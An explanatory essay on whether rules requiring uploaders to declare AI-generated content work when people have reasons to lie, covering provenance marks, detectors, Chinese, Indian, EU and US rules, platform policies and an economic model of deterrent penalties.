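# Do rules that make people declare AI-generated content work when they have reasons to lie?

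## What a declaration is, and who has a reason to lie

Generative AI tools turn a short written request into a picture, recording or video that many people cannot tell from the real thing. Large platforms have responded by requiring people who publish such material to say that AI made it. YouTube has this rule for its creators, TikTok and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) have similar ones, and laws in the European Union and China impose further duties.

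A *declaration* is the uploader's statement that AI made or materially altered a piece of content. The definition includes altered content because much of what people post mixes human and AI work. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (Gao, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review of the policies of 40 platforms, also counts work that people and software produced together as AI-generated content. The *declarer* is the person or organisation who owes the declaration, whether or not they make it, and *concealment* means publishing the content without declaring it. Viewers don't see the declaration itself but may see a *label*, such as the "AI info" tag on Instagram. Declarations usually produce labels, but a platform can also label a video whose uploader declared nothing, and a label can disappear when somebody copies the video to another site.

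### One video on its way to the viewer

On 15 June 2025, two days into the twelve-day war between Israel and Iran, a Facebook page that presented itself as a news source and had 161,000 followers posted a video of wrecked buildings, smoke and rubble. Text on the video read "Live now" and placed the scene in Haifa, a city in northern Israel, though the person posting was in the Philippines. Fact-checkers at Agence France-Presse (AFP) identified a very similar clip, which had started on TikTok, as false and AI-generated. The Facebook video got more than 700,000 views. These details come from *AI-Generated Video in Israel-Iran Conflict*, a March 2026 decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's choices about what to leave up and what to take down.

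A clip like this one passes through a tool, an uploader and a platform before anyone watches it, and each can record where it came from.

The tool can write its record into the file as a *watermark* or as *provenance metadata*. A watermark is a signal in the content itself. Some watermarks are visible, like the logo of OpenAI's video generator Sora, and others can be read only by software, like Google's SynthID, which is embedded in the pixels or the sound. Provenance metadata is stored alongside the content and gives the tool and the editing history. The common standard for it comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. Google's *Making it easier to understand how content was created and edited* explains that Pixel phones attach them to ordinary photographs too, so their presence alone doesn't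 prove that AI was used.

Metadata holds more information than a watermark but is easier to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists screenshots, resizing and changes of file format among the things that destroy it, which is why the company now adds a SynthID watermark as a second layer. Tools also differ in which signals they leave. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues inspected the output of ten popular generators for *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026). Google's Gemini left metadata, a verifiable C2PA record, a SynthID watermark and a visible mark, while Luma left only a visible mark. The absence of a signal is therefore weak evidence that content was not AI-generated. OpenAI's public checking tool gives no firm conclusion when it finds no signal, and Google's can rule out only Google's own generators.

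A declaration is the uploader's own record of whether content is AI-generated. On YouTube it takes one tap. YouTube's help page for the rule, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, tells creators to choose Yes or No in a field named "AI use". If they choose Yes, YouTube labels the video. Facebook had an equivalent tool when the Haifa video was posted, but the page's owner did not use it.

That left the platform, which can read any marks the tool added and can run a *detector*, software that estimates from the content itself whether AI made it. (The US standards agency NIST, as summarized by the law firm Baker McKenzie, uses "detection" more broadly to include reading metadata and watermarks.) At the time of the Haifa case, Meta could automatically label only still images, by reading their metadata. A video got a label if its uploader declared it or if somebody referred it to the company's in-house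 policy team. Six users reported the post nine times, and Meta's misinformation software queued it for outside fact-checkers, who never got to it. The video went out without a label, although several commenters worked out that it was AI.

Of these records, only the declaration depends on the uploader's honesty. A SynthID watermark is in the file no matter who posts it, and a detector runs the same way on every upload. Uploaders can attack these other records. OCPL's *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026) describes a busy trade in watermark removal, with free programs on GitHub and paid services on the shopping site Taobao. But an attack takes some effort and can fail, while an uploader can withhold a declaration by simply saying nothing.

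If only YouTube's detector prompted an AI label, the creator can in most cases remove it by answering No to the disclosure question. The creator cannot remove a label based on C2PA metadata, YouTube's own AI tools or a manual review. The label therefore depends on the creator's honesty when YouTube has only its detector's estimate to go on.

A declaration also applies only to a single upload and does not carry over when someone copies the video. ADF Magazine, which covers African security, describes an AI-made video telling a story in which Burkina Faso arrests a French aid worker for spying. The video first appeared on YouTube with a notice that it was a "work of fiction". Other accounts copied it to Facebook, TikTok and X, where it gained millions of views without the notice.

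### How detectors go wrong

A detector makes a *false positive* when it flags human-made content as AI and a *false negative* when it misses AI-made content. Most detectors return a score, and the platform decides how high the score must be before it acts. Lowering that threshold catches more AI-made content but also flags more human-made content, and raising it does the reverse. Reducing both errors requires a better detector.

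False negatives help people who conceal their use of AI, while false positives harm people who had nothing to declare. OCPL reports that writers on the Chinese platforms Rednote and Weibo complained that the software had flagged text they wrote themselves, and that illustrators livestreamed their drawing to prove that a person was doing it. Some people who are wrongly flagged then look for ways to avoid the flag, and end up learning the techniques dishonest users rely on.

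### Four kinds of declarer

Uploaders differ in how much their content is still worth to them once it carries a label, and this is the difference that matters for a declaration rule.

Some people have no reason to hide their use of AI, and may benefit from declaring it. Instagram began offering an optional "AI creator" label for whole accounts in May 2026, and Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* quotes the in-app pitch that it "builds trust". An artist whose followers come for AI art loses nothing by accepting the label. Others declare out of fairness. One respondent in *Ownership in AI-Assisted Everyday Tasks* (2026), talking about everyday work rather than social media, would mention the AI because "otherwise I'd be taking way more credit than I deserve". Not everyone Instagram wanted to label themselves evidently did so, since the platform later replaced the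 label with an "AI-generated profile" tag and, according to MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label*, stopped recommending accounts that feature an AI persona without the tag.

The *unaware or confused* declarer is willing to comply but does not know that there is anything to declare. Some do not realize that their content is AI-generated. After thieves robbed the Louvre in October 2025, a realistic AI-generated clip of the robbery spread across X, TikTok, YouTube and Facebook, and AFP found a version on TikTok with the Sora logo still visible. Many people seemed to think the clip was real. Someone who reposted it believing it was real, and answered No to a question about AI, would have made a false statement without lying.

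Others know which software they used but misjudge whether they need to declare it. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed a creator of finance posts for an Instagram magazine who used generative fill, a tool that extends a picture with invented detail, to fit images to a page layout. The creator had declared none of these edits because they seemed minor, which is a reasonable but risky guess. YouTube exempts beauty filters, a cloned copy of the creator's own voice, and an AI backdrop that simulates a moving car, but it requires a declaration for AI footage of a surfer in Maui in a travel advertisement. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) lists beauty filters, AI-written captions, extended backgrounds and face swaps as borderline cases that don't fit a simple split between real and fake. Platforms have misjudged the line too. In 2024 Meta put its "Made with AI" label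 on content with only small AI edits, which surprised the creators, and then changed the wording to "AI info", according to Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*.

The *commercially tempted* declarer knows the rule and knows that it applies, but a label would make the content less valuable, though not worthless. The finance creator belongs partly in this group, having worried that viewers would see a label, assume that AI had made the whole post and scroll past. Another artist in the same interviews described the backlash against a colleague who had used AI only to adjust the colours of an animation. YouTube assures creators that a declaration will not limit a video's audience or earnings, but that promise covers only YouTube's own systems, and these creators fear how viewers will react. Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026), in *When Is Self-Disclosure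 Optimal?*, build their economic model of declaration rules around a creator of this type. In the model, viewers mark down labelled content and detectors miss some of what creators hide, so a creator can gain by hiding AI use. Because tempted creators weigh the consequences of declaring against those of hiding, a platform can change their decision by changing those consequences. Meta's rule of 2 December 2026, reported by Harrison Dupré (2026) in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, limits the reach of undeclared realistic content until the creator declares it or asks for a review.

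A label makes the content useless to the *deceiver*. A fraudster who clones a grandson's voice to ask for bail money gets nothing if the recording comes with a notice that AI made it. Covert political operators also have no use for a label, because it invites questions and they want to hide who they are. The Oversight Board cites research on a network of fake profiles on X, allegedly associated with Israel, that urged Iranians to push back against their government during the 2025 war. The Board also wrote that the owner of the Haifa page "would not have revealed their deception by self-disclosing AI use".

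That page was also eligible to earn money through Stars, Meta's tipping scheme, so a wish for income does not separate the tempted from the deceivers. How much value the content keeps once it is labelled does separate them, though real people can be hard to classify even by that test. In December 2025 a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso posted a fake news report of a coup in France, which drew more than 12 million views. He told AFP, in an interview that appeared as Arab News' *Burkinabe teen behind viral French 'coup' video has no regrets* (2025), that he wanted advertising money and had settled on AI-made fake news because it brought more traffic. The video earned him seven euros. He has since used it to advertise paid coaching in AI video, and a label would hardly hurt that business, since a convincing fake demonstrates the skill he is selling. But he also said that he made the video "to scare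 people", and a clear label would have defeated that purpose.

### Three questions that people run together

Whether declaration rules work can mean whether people declare AI-generated content, whether viewers learn anything from the labels, or whether deception decreases. A rule can succeed on one of these measures and fail on another.

The usual measure of compliance is the *compliance rate*, the share of content requiring declaration that uploaders actually declared. It doesn't identify the uploaders who didn't declare. If every hobbyist and advertiser on Facebook had declared their AI-generated content in June 2025, the compliance rate would have been high, but the Haifa video would still have reached 700,000 views without a label. The few per cent of content left undeclared can cause most of the harm, because deceivers have the strongest reason not to declare.

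Whether viewers learn from a label depends on how it looks and how they interpret it. For a time, the fake coup video carried a label with the wording "this content may have been digitally created or altered to seem real", according to the fact-checking site Misbar (2025). A viewer who noticed that small line learned only that the video might have been created or altered digitally. Even from a definite label, viewers learn only the content's origin. Germani and Spitale (2026) object in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels* that such labels give no information about whether content is true and may encourage misplaced trust in unlabelled content.

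A video can be AI-generated and still depict an event that happened. During the same war, Israel's foreign minister shared a video of an attack on Evin Prison in Tehran. Forensic analysts later judged the footage likely to be AI-generated, but the attack had happened. An accurate label would have informed viewers about the footage, but could have led them to conclude wrongly that there was no attack. Conversely, genuine footage of an old explosion with a caption naming the wrong city deceives people without any AI, and no rule about AI requires the uploader to declare it.

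Deception falls only if misleading content reaches or convinces fewer people. Declarations from willing uploaders do little to achieve this. When a hobbyist posts an AI-generated video of a tornado and labels it, the compliance rate rises and viewers learn that the video is AI-generated, but the hobbyist was never trying to fool them.

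## Who must declare what: laws and platform rules

Someone who posts a clip like the fake Haifa video on a Chinese platform must declare it, even if they post only as a hobby, but the European Union's AI Act doesn't require a hobbyist to declare the same clip. Laws differ on who must declare, what content they must declare, whether anyone has to check the declaration, and what notice viewers should get.

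### China

Four Chinese government agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025 that took effect on 1 September 2025. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an unofficial English translation of the full text. Article 10 requires anyone who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform to declare it on their own initiative and apply the platform's label.

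Article 3 defines that content as text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes or other information that AI generated or synthesized. The content doesn't have to be realistic, so people must declare a cartoon dragon as well as a fake news report. The measures don't exempt people who post for fun. They also don't specify how much AI editing brings a photograph under the definition, so someone like the finance creator, who extended pictures with generative fill, has to guess whether to declare them.

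Companies that run AI generators must write a record into each file's metadata. They must also add a label that people can see or hear where the output could confuse or mislead the public, according to the questions and answers accompanying the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《人工智能生成合成内容标识办法》的通知* (2025), the official notice of the measures. The label can be very discreet. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China’s AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* (2026) translates an article by Yu Yonghe, who heads a technology bureau at the regulator. Yu describes a small "AI" mark for text, modelled on the trademark sign, and an audio rhythm that spells A and I in Morse code, which listeners won't understand unless they know the convention.

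Users can ask the company that runs a generator for a copy without the visible label. The company may agree if its user agreement makes the labelling duty clear, and it must keep a log for at least six months. The user must then declare the content before publishing it. The user's honesty matters most here because viewers see no label on the copy, though the file should still contain metadata that the platform can read.

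Under Article 6, if an upload's metadata identifies it as AI-generated, the platform must tell viewers that it is. If the metadata doesn't identify it as AI-generated but the uploader does, the notice must say that it *might be* AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds a visible label or other traces of generation, the notice must say that the content is *suspected* of being AI-generated.

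A user's own declaration therefore leads to the "might be" notice, which is odd, since the uploader usually knows whether AI made the picture. The agencies may not have wanted platforms to vouch for a statement that nobody had verified. Inside Privacy (2025) describes this category as content that "the user reports" as AI-generated, which a reader could mistake for a complaint from a viewer. But the Chinese text uses the same verb, 声明 ("declare"), as it does for the publisher's duty in Article 10, so the declaration comes from the uploader.

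The wording also does little to reward honesty. Many viewers will see little difference between the "suspected" label on a post whose uploader concealed AI use and got caught and the "might be" label on an honest uploader's post.

Platforms must check the metadata, but they do not have to run a detector. Inside Privacy interprets the rules as requiring platforms to have mechanisms for detecting AI labels. Yu writes that the regulator did not make detection of AI-generated content mandatory because it considered what platforms can manage, and that the system combines users' declarations with the traces that platforms identify. Yu's article is a promotional piece by an official, but it matches the rules on this point. Article 6 sets out what a platform must do once it has found traces, and no article requires it to search for them. If an uploader strips the metadata and does not declare the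 video as AI-generated, the platform can apparently publish it without a label and without breaking the rules, although the uploader has broken Article 10 twice.

### India

India does require platforms to check uploaders' declarations. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology amended the rules for online platforms on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later. The new Rule 4(1A) covers "significant social media intermediaries", meaning platforms with more than five million users. According to SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026* (2026), these platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, verify the answer and label synthetic content, all before the post goes live. The legal duty falls on the platform, and uploaders have to declare because the platform must ask them.

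India's rule covers less content than China's. Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content* quotes the definition of "synthetically generated information", which covers audio and visual material that "appears to be real, authentic, or true" and shows a person or event in a way people are likely to find indistinguishable from reality. This excludes the cartoon dragon and all AI-written text but would include the fake Haifa video.

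Routine edits such as colour correction and noise reduction are also exempt, according to *India’s Synthetic Media Rules Build Enforcement on the Wrong Foundation* (2026) by WITNESS, a human rights organisation that works with video evidence and commented on the draft rules. The draft would have required a visible label over 10 per cent of the content. The final version requires a prominent label but doesn't fix its size, and platforms may not let users remove it.

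The main dispute is over Rule 4(1A)(b), which requires "appropriate technical measures, including automated tools or other suitable mechanisms" to check whether a declaration is accurate. WITNESS objects that detectors are far from reliable enough for this. In its own benchmark, detectors' results varied with file type and context, with significant rates of false positives and false negatives.

The number of uploads makes the problem worse. Suppose a platform receives ten million genuine uploads a day and its detector wrongly flags one in a hundred. It would put an AI label on 100,000 genuine posts every day. Because the check comes before publication, staff could not review that many cases without holding up the posts. WITNESS is particularly worried about authentic footage of human rights abuses, since the rules give people no right to be notified or to appeal when their content is wrongly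 flagged.

Whether this makes the rule infeasible depends on what counts as verification. The rule requires appropriate measures, so a platform that runs a reasonable detector on every upload may comply even when the detector is wrong. "Verified" would then mean only that a detector found nothing. A stricter reading would require correct answers, which no platform can supply for every upload. Platforms also have a reason to label too much, because one that knowingly lets unlabelled synthetic content through risks losing its legal protection against liability for what users post, while the rules provide no remedy for a user whose content is wrongly labelled.

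WITNESS would rather have AI developers embed provenance records when content is made. It notes that the Indian rules might formally cover developers but in practice put the burden on platforms. Chinese platforms can look for the metadata that Chinese generators must add, while Indian platforms have to verify more with less information. Provenance records have the gaps already described, but a platform that can read one doesn't have to rely on a detector, which can be wrong.

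### European Union

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for the makers and users of AI tools. The *provider*, who develops a system and puts it on the market, must mark its output in a form that software can read. The *deployer*, who uses the system, must label deepfakes and some AI-written texts for the people who see them. Of the two, only the deployer makes a declaration. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that deployers cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark, since viewers must be able to see or hear the notice without special tools.

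The guidelines are not binding, but they show how the Commission reads the law. The Act does not apply to deployers who use AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity. The Commission's examples of exempt use include individuals who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media, which narrows the law a great deal. A draft from May 2026 had said that deepfakes people make publicly available were not exempt.

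An unpaid partisan who fakes a politician's speech and posts it therefore seems to owe no disclosure, despite having a strong reason to deceive. Anyone who regularly gains an economic benefit counts as professional. The Burkinabe teenager earned only seven euros from his fake coup video, but he sells coaching in AI video, so somebody in his position would probably owe a disclosure now. Living outside the EU would not exempt them, because the guidelines cover deployers abroad who foresee that people in the EU will see the content, including those who post deepfakes on the open internet.

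Under the Act, a deepfake is a picture, recording or video that AI made or altered, that looks or sounds like existing people, things, places or events, and that somebody would wrongly take for genuine or true. The Commission reads "existing" loosely, so content showing an invented person who could plausibly exist meets that condition. An advertising image that makes a product look better than it does in real life can be a deepfake, but an image of a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower is not. The deployer need not intend to deceive anyone. Photorealism alone doesn't decide whether something is a deepfake, because the test also depends on what the likely audience expects. If children or elderly people are likely to see the content, it can be enough that it would fool them.

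Minor edits usually fall outside the definition. The guidelines mention colour correction, noise reduction and background extensions that have little effect on how people judge the content, so the finance creator's generative fill would probably need no label in the EU. Satire and evidently artistic or fictional works still need a disclosure, but the disclosure can take a form that doesn't spoil the work.

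The rule for text is narrower. Deployers must disclose that a text is AI-generated if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. A spelling check does not count as review. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written summary of a council meeting without a label if an editor has checked the facts, while a website that posts unreviewed AI articles on EU policy must label them.

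No one has to check before publication that content complies with the AI Act. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers under the Act, and the Commission only encourages them to preserve marks and labels. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks and lists prominent marking of deepfakes as one way to do it. National authorities enforce the AI Act's duties and can act on complaints, but a video may already have been viewed a million times by then.

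The disclosure duty has applied since 2 August 2026. The marking duty started on the same day for new systems, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. The guidelines limit this delay to the marking duty. A company that made a deepfake with an old tool in September 2026 therefore had to label it, even though the tool did not yet have to mark the file. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a web page of questions and answers, gives the impression that the delay covers deployers too, because it mentions an exception for existing systems without limiting it to marking.

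A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, adds practical requirements for those who sign it, summarized in Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* (2026). Providers must generally use at least two kinds of machine-readable mark and offer a way to detect them. Deployers must place labels where people notice them at first exposure, and they can use EU icons that distinguish fully AI-generated content from AI-modified content. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer when there is nowhere to show a visual one.

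The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) doesn't extend the law. Authorities will mainly check whether signatories follow it, while companies that don't sign have to show that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026. The code makes compliance easier for businesses that already intend to comply, but it doesn't help people who want to deceive. Its deployer section, whose drafting Anja Bechmann, Giovanni De Gregorio and Madalina Botan led, acknowledges that labels don't show whether content is trustworthy.

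### United States

American declaration duties come mainly from the states, and each law covers a narrow kind of content. A New York law, signed in December 2025 and effective 9 June 2026, requires whoever produces an advertisement to conspicuously disclose any "synthetic performer", meaning an AI-made figure that looks like a human performer but is not recognizable as any real one. An AI-generated landscape behind a real actor therefore needs no notice. The duty applies only if the producer actually knows that the figure is synthetic. Audio advertisements are exempt, and the newspaper or website that runs the advertisement is not liable.

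New York also has a 2024 election rule that requires people who distribute a political communication containing realistic manipulated media to disclose the manipulation if they know about it. California's AB 2355, in force since January 2025, requires political committees to add a notice to advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered. Neither state requires anyone to verify the disclosure before the material runs. A registered committee that reports its spending is fairly easy to hold responsible. An anonymous account that posts a fake recording of a candidate is much harder to find, and the California rule does not cover it unless a committee is behind it.

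California tried to go further with two laws. AB 2655 would have required large platforms to block or label deceptive election content, and AB 2839 restricted people who distributed it. A federal judge struck down both in August 2025, the first because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that protects platforms from liability for users' posts, and the second because it violated the right to free speech. These obstacles make it harder for American lawmakers than for Indian ones to require platforms to police declarations.

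The California AI Transparency Act (SB 942) does not rely on uploaders to declare AI content. It requires companies with large generative AI systems to embed hidden provenance information in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible label, and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start date to 2 August 2026 and requires large online platforms, from 1 January 2027, to check files for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and let users see it. WITNESS supports this approach because the law calls for an industry standard without prescribing a particular technology. If a file arrives without provenance data, the platform has none to show, and the law does not require anyone to ask the uploader.

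### The platforms' own rules

Most uploaders encounter the duty to declare as a question on an upload screen. Platform rules apply to all users, including the hobbyists whom EU law does not cover, and they apply even where no law requires a declaration.

YouTube's rule covers realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered. When the company introduced it in March 2024, its examples were a real person appearing to do something they did not do, altered footage of a real event or place, and a realistic scene that never happened. Clearly unrealistic content such as animation and the small production aids already described are exempt. YouTube first placed most labels in the expanded description, where many viewers would not look, and put a more prominent label on the player only for sensitive topics such as health and elections. Creators can usually overrule YouTube's detector, so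 it adds only a weak check.

Since 2023, TikTok has required creators to label AI-generated content that contains realistic images, audio or video. It encourages but doesn't require labels on other AI-generated content. In 2024 it began reading Content Credentials and automatically labeling content when they show that AI made it. Viewers may therefore see a label from the creator or one from TikTok, and the two have different wording.

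Meta requires users to declare photorealistic video and realistic-sounding audio, and now enforces this with the reach limits of December 2026. It labels still images mainly automatically, from their metadata, so someone who uploads a realistic AI-generated photograph with its metadata stripped may never be asked to declare it. The "AI info" label looks the same to most viewers whether it comes from a user's declaration or from automatic labelling. Instagram's "AI-generated profile" tag is a separate requirement that applies to an account rather than a single post.

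X started with a different rule. Its 2020 policy on synthetic and manipulated media prohibits deceptive media that could cause harm, whether or not AI made it, and allows the company to label or remove such posts. The policy doesn't prohibit harmless but realistic AI videos. In March 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that creators must disclose AI-generated videos of armed conflict or temporarily lose revenue sharing. This penalty threatens people who earn money on X but has little effect on covert operators who don't.

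YouTube, TikTok and Meta all require a declaration only for realistic content, as India does. This spares people who post AI art or cartoons, but uploaders must judge how their own work will look to others. An uploader who wants to avoid the label can decide that nobody would mistake the video for real. China's broader definition removes that excuse, but it also requires far more labels on content that would fool no one.

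The table compares the regimes, leaving out exemptions for minor edits and artistic works.

| Regime | Who must declare | What triggers the duty | Who must check | What viewers see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, since 1 September 2025 | Anyone who publishes the content | Any AI-generated text, image, audio, video or virtual scene | Platforms must read metadata but need not run a detector | "Might be" AI-generated after a declaration alone; a firm notice if metadata confirms it |
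| India, since 20 February 2026 | Uploaders, because large platforms must ask them | Realistic audio or visual content showing a person or event | Large platforms, before publication | A prominent label |
| EU, since 2 August 2026 | Professional users of AI systems | Deepfakes, and public-interest text without editorial review | Nobody before publication | A visible or audible label, with an optional EU icon |
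| New York advertising law, start date 9 June 2026 | Producers of advertisements who know of the AI use | A synthetic human performer | Nobody before publication | A conspicuous notice in the advertisement |
| New York election law, since 2024 | Distributors who know of the manipulation | Realistic manipulated media in political communications | Nobody before publication | A notice of manipulation |
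| California AB 2355, since January 2025 | Political committees | Advertisements that AI generated or substantially altered | Nobody before publication | A notice in the advertisement |
| California SB 942 and AB 853, start dates 2 August 2026 and 1 January 2027 | No uploader | Output of large AI systems | Platforms must look for provenance data from 2027 | Provenance information, if the file still has it |
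| YouTube | Creators | Realistic content that AI generated or meaningfully altered | YouTube uses metadata and its own detector | An AI label |
| TikTok | Creators | Realistic images, audio and video | TikTok reads Content Credentials | A label from the creator or from TikTok |
| Meta | Users | Photorealistic video and realistic audio | Meta reads metadata in still images and limits undeclared realistic content | An "AI info" label |
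| X | Creators who share in revenue | AI-generated videos of armed conflict | X polices deceptive media under a separate ban | The creator's disclosure, or a label from X |

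## When lying pays: a model of the uploader's choice

When a platform's upload screen asks about AI use, an uploader who has used it is certain to lose some of the audience by answering Yes. Answering No avoids that loss if the platform never finds out, but usually leads to a larger one if it does. Wu and colleagues express this gamble as a formula in a model published in January 2026, which can be used to work out how large a penalty must be before an uploader who cares only about money will declare.

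### The deterrent penalty

Suppose an unlabeled AI-generated item earns its uploader v in revenue from viewers' attention, on a scale where a handmade item earns 1. With a label, it earns f·v, where f is between 0 and 1. Uploaders who lose little by declaring have an f close to 1, deceivers have an f of 0, and the tempted creators are in between. Researchers can measure f by showing people the same item with and without a label.

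If the uploader conceals, the platform finds out with probability β, the detection probability. The item then gets its label anyway. Viewers also mark it down by a further factor k, because they now know that the creator hid something, and the platform imposes a penalty p, which can stand for removal, reduced reach or lost earnings. With probability 1 − β nobody notices and the item earns its full v. The two choices therefore bring, on average:

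- Declaring: f·v
- Concealing: β(f·k·v − p) + (1 − β)v

The cost of making the item drops out, since the uploader has used AI either way. So does the platform's commission, which takes the same share of both. Declaring pays when

f·v ≥ β(f·k·v − p) + (1 − β)v

Moving the terms around gives a version that is easier to read:

(1 − f)v ≤ β[(1 − f·k)v + p]

On the left is what the label costs for certain. On the right is the chance of getting caught, multiplied by everything the uploader loses when that happens. The deterrent penalty is the p that makes the two sides equal:

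p = v[(1 − β) − f(1 − βk)] / β

A negative result means that the uploader declares without any threat.

Wu and colleagues use k = 0.8 and β = 0.6 in their figures. With those values, suppose an item is worth 1 without a label and 0.3 with one. The creator earns 0.3 by declaring and, if there is no penalty, an average of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.544 by concealing. To remove the difference of 0.244, a penalty that falls on six concealers in ten has to be about 0.41. If the platform catches only two in ten, the penalty has to be 2.74, almost three times the item's full value.

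The table gives the deterrent penalty for other cases, again for an item worth 1 and k = 0.8.

| Share of value kept under a label (f) | β = 0.6 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | none needed | 0.64 | 3.64 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 1.48 | 7.48 |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 2.74 | 13.24 |
| 0 | 0.67 | 4 | 19 |

Wu and colleagues assume that β is above one half, so the last two columns extend their formula beyond the range they studied. The comparison between declaring and concealing does not depend on that assumption, but their results about the platform's profit do.

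The bottom row shows the deceiver, for whom f = 0. The formula reduces to (1 − β)/β, so at a detection probability of one in twenty the penalty has to be 19 times the item's value. The trust discount k makes no difference, because a labelled fake is already worth nothing to the uploader. Even a penalty of 19 would not lead the deceiver to declare. It would only reduce the average return on concealment to zero, the same as for a labelled fake, and a deceiver with nothing to gain either way would not bother to post, so for this kind of uploader a declaration rule works as a ban enforced by a fine.

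The teenager in Burkina Faso earned seven euros from his fake coup video. If we count only that money and set β at 0.05, the penalty needed to deter him is 133 euros. A platform would have to charge this on top of taking back the seven euros, because the formula already assumes that a deceiver's item earns nothing once exposed. The platform has no obvious way to collect 133 euros from a teenager abroad.

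### The older argument about crime

Economists have reasoned this way about lawbreaking since 1968, when Gary Becker published the essay reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. In his account, a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. Offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Likewise, the tempted creator in the model need not be less honest than the hobbyist who declares, since the creator's larger loss from labelling is enough to explain the difference.

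Becker's essay also explains why it is tempting to make up for weak detection with harsh punishment. If offenders care only about the average outcome, halving the chance of conviction and doubling the punishment leaves deterrence unchanged, while policing costs less. By this logic, the cheapest policy is to catch almost nobody and punish those few extremely harshly. The uploader's formula allows the same substitution, because only the product of β and p matters if we ignore the label and trust losses.

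A larger penalty can only partly make up for a lower chance of detection, because nobody can pay more than they have and because people differ in their attitude to risk. Becker showed that if people respond more to the certainty of punishment than to its severity, then offenders must on balance like risk. Judges have long believed that people respond this way, and early estimates for seven American felonies suggested the same. If deceivers resemble those offenders, a platform gets less from doubling its penalty than from doubling its detection probability, which is harder to do. A creator who lives off one channel and dreads losing it tends to avoid risk, and may declare at a penalty well below the one in the table.

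*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1991) analyses a scheme even closer to declaration, in which people can report their own harmful acts, as firms do when they report a spill. Anyone who reports pays a fixed sanction, while anyone who stays silent pays a larger one if an inspection catches them. People report when the fixed sanction is no bigger than the expected sanction for not reporting, which is the uploader's inequality with the label in place of the fixed sanction. The scheme saves money because inspectors don't need to investigate people who have reported themselves, just as a platform doesn't need to run a detector on a video whose uploader has declared it AI-generated.

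The authority in that scheme can always make confession attractive, because it sets the fine for those who confess. If its inspectors catch one offender in twenty, it can charge those who confess a twentieth of the full fine. A platform can't do this, because viewers' reactions determine how much an uploader loses by labeling a video. It can word the label gently or promise not to reduce the video's reach, which may raise f for the finance creator but can't raise it for someone whose fake only works if people believe it.

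### Why a platform might not want honesty

So far we have let the penalty, p, take whatever value was needed. Wu and colleagues go on to ask which penalty a profit-seeking platform would choose, and whether it would want a declaration rule or would rather label whatever a detector flags, without asking uploaders anything. In their model, the platform moves first, then creators choose how to work, then viewers respond. The platform earns a commission on engagement and keeps nothing from the penalties.

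Creators can now also make the item by hand, which costs c. Making it with AI costs a fraction δ of c. Creators who would lose most from a label work by hand, those who would lose little use AI and declare it, and those in the middle may use AI and conceal it.

In the authors' figures, c is 0.5 and the commission is 30 per cent. Suppose, for illustration, that AI cuts the cost to 0.15 and that AI items are as good as handmade ones, so v = 1. Without a declaration rule, five in six creators use AI, and average engagement is 0.79, compared with 1 if everybody worked by hand. With a rule and a penalty of 0.23, half the creators work by hand, the other half use AI and all declare it, and average engagement rises to 0.875.

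A penalty of 0.23 is enough here to stop a creator with an f of 0.3 from hiding, although the table gives 0.41. The smaller penalty is enough because it makes working by hand better than hiding, so the creator does that instead of declaring. A deceiver doesn't have that option. The owner of the Haifa page could not have filmed wrecked buildings in Israel from the Philippines, and the nearest substitute for the AI clip would have been old footage with a false caption.

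The platform and the creator both earn from engagement, so for any given AI item they agree on whether a label is good for business. But a creator who switches to AI saves 0.35 and will accept a somewhat smaller audience in exchange. The platform also earns less from the smaller audience and gets none of the saving. It uses the penalty to make up for this difference, and honesty is a by-product. Over a middle range of v, the best penalty for the platform is c(1 − δ)(1 − βk) / β(1 − r), where r is the commission. This penalty is proportional to the saving c(1 − δ), so the platform would set it at zero if AI saved creators nothing.

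The best penalty eventually falls to zero as AI content improves and v rises. In the example, nobody conceals while v is below 0.65, so no penalty is needed. Between 0.65 and 1.3, the best penalty is just high enough to stop all concealment, and it climbs to 0.43. Above 1.3 the platform holds it at 0.43 and lets some creators conceal. At v = 1.5, about 22 per cent work by hand, 21 per cent conceal and 56 per cent declare. At about 1.63 the platform drops the penalty altogether. AI items now draw so much more attention than handmade ones that the platform no longer wants to push anyone back to working by hand, and forcing a label onto AI items would only shrink their audience. Everybody uses AI, and only the 23 per cent of creators with an f above 0.77 declare, because the label hurts them less than the risk of exposure.

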